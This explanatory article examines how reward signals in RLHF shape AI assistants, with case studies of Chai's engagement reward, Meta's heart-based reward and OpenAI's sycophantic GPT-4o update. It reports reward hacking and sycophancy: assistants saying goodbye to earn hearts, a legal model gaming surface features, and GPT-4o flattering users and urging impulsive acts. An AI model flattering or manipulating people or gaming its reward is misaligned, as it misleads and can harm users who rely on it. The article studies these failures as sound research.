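# Choosing reward signals for AI assistants that do not optimise for engagement

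## How rewards shape an assistant, and the kinds of signal available

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer has trained it further to answer questions and carry out requests. In much of this further training, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any source of these scores is a reward signal, such as a person comparing two answers, a stream of thumbs-up clicks, a program that checks a sum, or a second model that grades answers against written criteria.

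An assistant acquires whatever habits earn it a high score, so the choice of reward signal matters. One tempting signal is engagement, meaning how much people use the product, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. An assistant rewarded for engagement could become quicker and more accurate, but it could also learn to flatter people and prolong conversations, and nobody could tell from the score alone which had happened. Researchers have therefore proposed other signals, including judgements people make once they know an answer's consequences, agreement between people who usually disagree, balanced approval between groups, and written standards. All of these feed into much the same training procedure, which determines how much damage a flaw in the signal can do.

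### One training step

Before any scoring starts, the developer trains a base model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. The base model alone makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about Florida politics, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences.

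The next step is scoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them, and shifts the model toward the responses that rated well and away from those that rated badly. Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, chooses its words partly at random, so four attempts give four different answers. Say they score 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4, an average of 0.5. A common version of the method then makes the words of the two above-average answers slightly more probable and the words of the other two slightly less so. Training repeats this process with new prompts many thousands of times.

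The update uses only the score. If the best-scoring answer was candid about the risk and also opened with a compliment, both candour and compliments become a little more likely. Training can separate the two only through other answers that contain one without the other.

### Fitting a reward model

Training requires far more scores than people can supply by hand, and nobody has found a formula for a good answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a hand-written reward often favours behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, so the learner can score well by producing that behaviour without succeeding. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give. The whole procedure is called reinforcement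 learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual raw material is a choice. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which, as Lambert notes, is far easier than writing a good answer. To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, while a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, two points 88 per cent and three points 95 per cent. For each recorded choice, the developer computes a loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if two points lower. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to minimise the average loss. Only the differences between scores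 affect the predictions, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. He calls the formula "a useful approximation".

The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people pick one answer over the other, not how much better off that answer leaves them. If 88 raters in 100 prefer the answer with the friendlier opening, it leads by two points, the same lead it would have if 88 in 100 preferred it for catching a dangerous drug interaction. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to account for the strength of preference by requiring strongly preferred answers to lead by a larger margin, but it dropped the idea for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Anthropic's early raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, and the company then reduced each mark to a win or loss.

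A single score also reflects many factors. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

### The KL penalty and the mixing of signals

A reward model is most trustworthy on answers that resemble the ones its raters saw. To keep the policy near that region, developers have usually subtracted a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

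KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers the policy now writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the policy that maximises the objective by multiplying each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a reward one point higher than a rival's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for equally large moves toward accuracy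 or flattery.

Many developers now use a small fixed β, and some use none. According to Lambert, Zhipu AI removed the penalty for GLM-5, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without one. Those recipes rely heavily on tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run, where Lambert considers the reward much harder to over-optimise. Advice about a marriage or a job offer can't be checked in this way.

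Developers also combine signals, scoring each answer in several ways and weighting the scores. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's published description of intended behaviour. A signal with a small weight can still have the most influence. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, and further training could raise accuracy by a tenth of a point or approval by a full point. The accuracy gain would add 0.08 to the total and the approval gain 0.20, so training would mainly push towards approval. Lambert offers a similar intuition in *Lecture 9*, that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to move.

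### Why a proxy stops tracking its target

Every signal of this kind is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured directly. A proxy can track its target well across ordinary answers and still fail once an assistant is trained to maximise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes much less useful once people start optimising for it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. While that answer is rare, the reward looks sound, because the better of the two common answers scores higher. The table below applies the formula for the best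 policy under a KL penalty, assuming for illustration that the starting model gives the three answers 50, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Share of each answer (%) | Average reward | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50 / 45 / 5 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 74 / 17 / 9 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 58 / 0 / 42 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 15 / 0 / 85 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

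The reward rises with each row of the table. Quality rises at first, because the policy drops the mediocre second answer, then falls well below its starting level as the third answer becomes dominant.

Experiments on real language models show the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, who were too expensive to consult throughout training. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a policy against the proxies and scored it with both. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and fell, though the fall came later and was gentler when the proxy was larger. Because the gold model is also a learned model, the exact curves may not hold for people. Anthropic got a compatible result by splitting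 its human preference data in half and fitting a reward model to each half. It trained a policy against one model, and by Lambert's account the gains stopped carrying over to the other at around 150,000 training samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on the preference data, without a reward model.

Optimising hard against a proxy can fail for two reasons. First, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation moves the policy toward kinds of answer that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are effectively guesses. Second, the highest scores go to some excellent answers and some that the proxy overrates, and the mix depends on whether extreme quality or extreme error is more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that further optimisation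 stays useful if extreme quality is more common. As extreme errors become more common, the link between score and quality weakens to nothing and can then turn negative. Lambert's summary, that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it, is stronger than this result supports. But to know which case applies, a developer would need to measure true quality at the extremes, and developers use a proxy because they lack such a measure.

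Training on some proxy rewards never improves the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

### Reward, release test and business target

A company can use the same measure as a reward in training, as a test for choosing which version of a model to release, and as a business target. Engagement can therefore shape a product even when it is not part of the reward. For example, a developer might train ten versions purely on accuracy, let a small group of users try each, and release the one that brings the most users back. The public then gets the most engaging of the ten, and the next round of training may well start from it.

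Selection of this kind can over-optimise a measure too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested best-of-n, a method without training in which the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Proxy and gold scores diverged there as well. Choosing among a handful of finished models is surely a much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, but a company applies it again with each release, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year. Before a release, OpenAI shows the candidate to a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Favourable results of this sort led it to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite the doubts of some expert testers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model against human judgements that were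 not used in its training, which helps only if those judgements measure something the reward did not already capture.

Business targets shape an assistant less directly. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of anonymous models. Lambert recounts that the version on the leaderboard was specially tuned for those voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and that the released version later ranked far lower. A measure that began as a test had become a marketing claim and then a training target.

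### Six kinds of signal

The available signals run from traces that people leave without thinking to criteria that somebody has deliberately written down.

- Behaviour, such as session length, return visits or a request for a fresh answer, costs almost nothing because the product can log it automatically, and it stands for whether people find the assistant worth using.
- Reactions, such as a thumbs-up or an emoji, cost the user one click and stand for satisfaction with a single answer.
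- Pairwise choices are cheap when users make them inside a product and expensive when paid annotators do (a small contract runs to about $500,000, by Lambert's estimate), and they stand for which of two answers is better.
- Considered judgements, for which raters check facts, reflect, or look back once the consequences are known, cost more time per rating and sometimes a long wait, and they aim at what people would endorse on reflection.
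- Agreement across groups requires ratings of the same item from people with different outlooks, plus some way of telling who usually disagrees with whom, and it aims at quality that does not depend on taking a side.
- Written standards take skilled labour to draft and revise but little to apply once a model does the grading, and they stand for whether an answer meets the criteria their authors chose.

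Behaviour supplies engagement signals. Reactions and pairwise choices are approval signals, direct expressions of liking or preference.

Grading by a model is cheap but calls for caution. Lambert observes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although synthetic data costs far less. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes AI feedback as less noisy than human feedback but more biased. That trade is doubtful when a model is optimised against the feedback, because random errors tend to cancel over many ratings, while training can find and exploit a consistent bias.

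What a rating means also depends on the rater's role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about the facts or about what a community believes, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Their role affects how to interpret disagreement. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, a 60–40 split is mostly error, which a majority vote can correct. If they are providing evidence of what a community believes, the split shows how that community is divided. If they have authority, how to treat the minority view is a question of fairness. Behaviour and reactions fit these roles least well because the user wasn't answering a stated question, so the developer has to guess what a click or a return visit meant.

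## Rewards taken from user behaviour and reactions

Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have each used the behaviour or reactions of ordinary users to decide which replies a chatbot should favour. Chai, whose app offers conversations with invented characters, favoured replies that kept people talking. Meta trained its assistant to earn heart emojis. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days. Each company got more of what it measured, but the side effects differed, partly because users produce these signals at different moments and for different reasons.

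### Chai: rewarding the next message

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, so the company had a plausible reason to treat time spent as success. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to lengthen conversations and bring users back without paying anyone to rate replies. They used GPT-J 6B, a small language model by current standards, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

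Instead of paid ratings, they used "pseudo-labels" extracted automatically from the app's records. One kind of label marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. If that number is two, the first eight replies in a ten-reply chat are labelled engaging and the last two unengaging. Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new one. A third used the star ratings that the app requests for about 5 per cent of replies.

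The researchers fitted a reward model, a version of the older language model GPT-2, to predict whether a reply would get the good label. They left the chatbot itself unchanged. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, which is the best-of-n method. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four made conversations about 14 per cent longer, but every extra draft takes computing time, and users notice delay. When the researchers deliberately slowed the chatbot by two seconds, conversations became 6 per cent shorter.

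They tested each reward model against the plain chatbot on randomly chosen users, usually for twelve hours, and gave the promising ones a thirty-day trial on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Their headline results are an increase of up to 70 per cent in conversation length, counted in user messages per session, and of more than 30 per cent in retention, the share of users still active on day thirty. They present the longer conversations as the cause of the better retention. The thirty-day comparison of three reward models gives that claim little support:

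| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a fresh reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, while the reward that barely lengthened them raised it twice as much. A likely reason is that users request a fresh reply in reaction to the particular reply they received, but can end a conversation for unrelated reasons.

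The star ratings support the same conclusion. Users gave the maximum four stars 84 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, within the margin of error, while one that predicted at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7 per cent. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding delightful ones.

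They also found that adding data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Using ten times as many logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5 points. A company with more traffic can therefore build a stronger engagement reward from its logs alone.

The company that ran the app reported these figures in a paper that still has "X%" where some results should be. The outcomes are all measures of use, so they don't show whether anyone was better off. That may be tolerable for an entertainment app, but the keep-talking label is perverse for an assistant that answers questions. Suppose a user leaves after the fourth reply solves her problem. If one further message is enough for a reply to count as engaging, the three failed replies get the good label and the successful one gets the bad label.

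### Meta: rewarding hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned those hearts into a training reward. Users attach a heart to only about one reply in a thousand, but Meta's traffic is large enough to make up for that. The researchers also wanted a signal with a clear meaning and some connection to longer-term satisfaction, which they measured by return visits.

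They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether the same people were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many messages they had sent at the start. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies that a user hearted was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. These effects are modest, since 8 per cent higher odds would raise an even chance of staying from 50 to 52 per cent. They are also correlations. People who already like the product probably give more hearts and come back more often. If so, a model that earns more hearts would not necessarily bring more people back.

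The reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, read up to ten turns of conversation and estimated the probability that the latest reply would receive a heart. The researchers trained it on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, a deliberately inflated share. Unlike a pairwise choice, a heart doesn't compare two answers, and a user may be reacting to the whole conversation rather than the last reply. To test how much the missing comparison matters, the researchers took a public set of Anthropic's paired preferences, discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 3 per cent.

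The heart model predicted users' reactions well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it ranked them correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. The model was much less reliable as a measure of quality. Its scores barely distinguished true answers from false ones, and they were lower for justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference.

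The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. Each version's reward had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert annotations, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so a cheerful but useless answer to a prompt scored for hearts was not directly penalised for being unhelpful. Meta gave each version to a random group of users and collected at least a million prompts per group.

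| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart reactions, against the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the middle version and 16 per cent in the last. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the last version's fall of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the first version's answer to the last version's about 56 times in 100. For the middle version, the figure is about 52 in 100. The loss of helpfulness is therefore slight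 at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one. Safety violations rose by about an eighth in both versions, so the researchers' summary that the models kept their helpfulness and safety seems generous.

The rate of hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in the middle version and 1,280 in the last. The researchers calculate that the middle version's 9.7 per cent gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user sends many, so the true range is probably wider. The last version's 28 per cent gain is more certain.

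The researchers read samples and ran a sentiment classifier to find out what had changed. Replies had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, at nearly the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant had also started to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version answered each message with another farewell. In another, the assistant responded to a user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day.

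The farewells are the clearest case of reward hacking in the experiment, but they can explain only a small part of the gain. If an extra "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, adding one to a further 2 per cent of replies raises the total number of hearts by about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent gain must have come from elsewhere, presumably the warmer tone, and it is much harder to judge how much of that was an improvement. Han and colleagues limited the hacking mainly by trying several weights and choosing a low one, though they suggest that a minimum helpfulness score would work better.

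Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without them, and they tended to bring conversations to a close. Chai's reward encouraged longer conversations. If someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, a reward for continued conversation favours a reply that prompts another message, perhaps by asking what kind of tap it is, while a reward for hearts favours brief encouragement and a friendly goodbye. Neither reward depends on whether the tap stops dripping. Rewarding approval and rewarding length can have opposite effects, so a developer can't assume that an approval signal will make an assistant clingy, or that taking session length out of the reward will make it candid.

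*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a second Meta project, a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that the company refined over fifteen generations explicitly to raise engagement. Meta released the models between July 2024 and April 2025. In week-long tests, seven of eight newly deployed models beat the baseline, with the best gains reaching 8.8 per cent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 per cent in depth. Instruction following also rose over the project, from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, so a more engaging chatbot need not be worse at doing what users ask. The developers combined reward models that estimated engagement with curated data and supervised training, so the overall gains do not isolate the engagement reward's effect.

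### OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In its account of the failure, OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because reward weights are relative, adding a new reward reduces the influence of the existing ones even if nobody lowers their weights. OpenAI also says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

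The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

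They also describe how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which small groups of users then tried. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The company released HH anyway. On this account, the company used clicks to train the model and return visits to help select it, and both signals rewarded the same fault.

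OpenAI's account is slightly different. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some worried more about the change in tone and style, and that some felt the behaviour was "slightly" off. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data than to the specialists' unease. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time, so the specialists had no measurements to weigh against the user data.

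The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded from complaints that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The thumbs reward's contribution is less certain than most retellings suggest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firm internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's head of model behaviour as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. But OpenAI describes its published assessment as early and attributes the problem to several changes. The assessment gives no weights and doesn't compare otherwise identical models with and without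 the clicks. Meta's experiment is informative because it includes that comparison.

The problem also seems to have been older than the update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the company had just restored, which it kept to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Testing a new version against one that already flatters users can show only whether they like the extra flattery.

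*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that user preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April through a method known inside the company as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily with this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did very well with users. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overuse could make the model unsafe. If the reporting is right, OpenAI saw the same pattern that Meta measured, in which users respond to a model's manner while its competence stays flat or declines.

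OpenAI promised changes in two statements. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The second, a fuller account published a few days later, dealt mainly with how models are released. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user tests looked good. It would also test for sycophancy, give hands-on testers more say, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

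Only the promise about long-term satisfaction concerns the reward itself, and it is hard to keep. Han and colleagues found very long-term signals such as retention much more difficult to model than hearts, because any one reply has so little effect on what happens over two weeks. At Chai, measuring retention once took thirty days, during which each group of users had to stay with the same chatbot. Users who return are also not necessarily satisfied. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use it more, but even then a high return rate would be a poor sign of benefit. OpenAI's spokesperson told the two reporters that the company watches return visits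 because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

### The "code red" memo and after

Commercial pressure soon made user signals attractive again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, links this to the strong reception of Google's Gemini 3 and reports that Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, to put more people to work on ChatGPT.

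The first reports of the memo did not mention user signals, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) noted that Altman had not said exactly which fixes should come first. About a week later, Schechner and colleagues reported that the memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They interpret this as a call for more training on signals such as one-click feedback, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. The quoted words could also refer to using these signals to choose between finished models, so the reporters' interpretation depends on their knowledge of the company.

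According to their article, user signals were attractive because they increased daily use. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the effect a "wow" bump, well beyond statistical significance, and Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the side effects. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, notes that Altman also wrote in the memo that he wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

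Altman's belief has some support. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting from October 2026, says that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and that, by the company's own figure, GPT-5 is less than a third as sycophantic as its predecessor. Outside researchers have also found improvement. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London rated GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence. These results don't show how much user clicks now count in training. OpenAI may have reduced their weight, or kept it and added a stronger penalty for flattery.

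Digital Trends counts at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and they are even weaker evidence that a particular reward did. The HH version was public for only a few days, while many of the conversations continued through the spring and summer on other versions.

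### The case for user signals

Han and colleagues make a reasonable case that developers should not ignore what users click, even after what happened with GPT-4o. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users at least know what they wanted from the exchange. A specialist may reward a thorough answer when the person asking wanted one line, or prefer a neutral tone that someone in distress finds cold. More careful rating does not remove this gap, because the annotators are applying the standard they were given.

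Negative signals deserve more trust than positive ones. A week after its own failure, OpenAI still maintained that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Chai's results fit this, since avoiding low ratings and requests for a new reply worked better than chasing top ratings. Complaints often identify a specific fault, such as code that does not run or an answer to a different question, whereas praise may reflect accuracy, a kind word or the user's good mood. But people also dislike correct answers and justified refusals, which is how Meta's reward model came to penalise refusals. A developer could send disliked answers to a checker before training on them and keep only the real failures. This would add much of the work that training directly on clicks avoids, but clicks are most useful for finding answers that need checking.

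Clicks are also more dependable for forecasting users' reactions than for training models. The 0.95 correlation between Meta's heart model and live reactions was measured on ten versions that Meta had not trained on hearts. Han and colleagues propose using the score to stop releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Under that proposal, a low heart score could be grounds for blocking a model, but a high score alone wouldn't be enough to approve one. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on favourable user numbers to approve a model despite the doubts of people who had talked to it at length.

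Clicks and return rates in the test groups had favoured HH, but within two days of its release users were posting examples of its flattery and explaining what was wrong with it. Those who complained may not have been typical, and a test group that tries a model for a short time may not see enough flattery to tire of it. Still, the episode suggests that a company loses much of what users know about an assistant when it records only their clicks.

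OpenAI has since used paid reviewers to score answers to users' own requests. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, relays an investigation by the technology publication 404 Media, which obtained internal documents and reviewers' guidelines. Hundreds of reviewers read real requests to ChatGPT, work out what the user wanted and score possible answers from 1 to 7, with reasons. Their criteria penalise excessive flattery, unsuitable emoji, mechanical prose and any pretence that ChatGPT has human feelings. Answers to real requests are thus scored by someone other than the user they might flatter.

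The arrangement has its own drawbacks. One reviewer in North America earned more than $50 an hour, and said that the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile. Reviewers also see private conversations. OpenAI filters out identifying details first, but some personal information may remain, and the setting that permits this use is on by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Reviewers also have to infer from the text what the user wanted, because they can't ask the user or find out whether the answer helped.

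## Why approval ratings favour flattery and manipulation

Most people want accurate answers from an assistant, so a large set of ratings may favour flattery only slightly. Training can still turn that slight preference into strong sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training moves the model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher, rather than matching how often raters chose each kind. The harder the developer optimises, the further the model moves.

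### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Write b for 1/β, so that a larger b means a weaker KL penalty and harder optimisation. The best policy under that penalty is then

π_b(y) = π_0(y) · exp(b·r(y)) / Z(b)

where π_0(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward, and Z(b) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Let g(y) be any feature of an answer, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of that feature under the trained policy is

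E_b[g] = Σ g(y) · π_0(y) · exp(b·r(y)) / Z(b)

Raising b changes both the top and the bottom of this fraction. Differentiating the top multiplies each term by r(y), which gives E_b[g·r]. Differentiating the bottom subtracts the average feature times the average reward. The result is

dE_b[g]/db = E_b[g·r] − E_b[g]·E_b[r] = Cov_b(g, r)

which is the covariance of the feature and the reward among the answers the policy currently writes. If answers with the feature score above average, the covariance is positive and harder optimisation makes the feature more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

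Suppose an assistant starts out agreeing with a user's mistaken belief half the time, and raters shown one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With b at 1, the trained policy agrees 55 per cent of the time, matching the raters' preference. With b at 10 (a β of 0.1), the odds of agreement rise about 7.4-fold, so the policy agrees about 88 per cent of the time. Even a 51 per cent preference leads to about the same rate when b is 50.

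The shift also depends on how often the model agrees at the start. In this example the covariance equals p(1 − p) × 0.2, where p is the current share of agreeing answers, so the shift is fastest when half the answers agree. With b at 10, a model that begins by agreeing 10 per cent of the time ends at 45 per cent, while one that begins at 1 per cent ends at 7 per cent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that a model is largely protected if it gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user believes. This protection is weak for questions about a quarrel or a career, where a model could plausibly answer either way.

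The example also gives every agreeing answer the same score. Real scores vary within each group, and hard optimisation depends mostly on the highest. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 19 in 20 agreeing answers score 0.5 and the twentieth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Corrections still score much higher on average. Starting from an even split, setting b to 1 reduces agreement to 42 per cent, but setting b to 4 raises it to 74 per cent because the charming answers dominate. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, so a developer who has checked that corrections score higher on average can't assume that strong optimisation will favour them.

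Picking the best of several drafts, as Chai's app did, also amplifies a bias, but only the ranking of the drafts matters. If drafts differed only in whether they agreed with the user, an app that wrote four and sent the top scorer would send an agreeing one 94 per cent of the time, however small the gap in reward. In practice, drafts differ in many other ways, so agreement decides the choice only when their scores are otherwise close.

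### Whether raters and reward models have this bias

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. According to Shapira and colleagues, the paper also found that an answer matching the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

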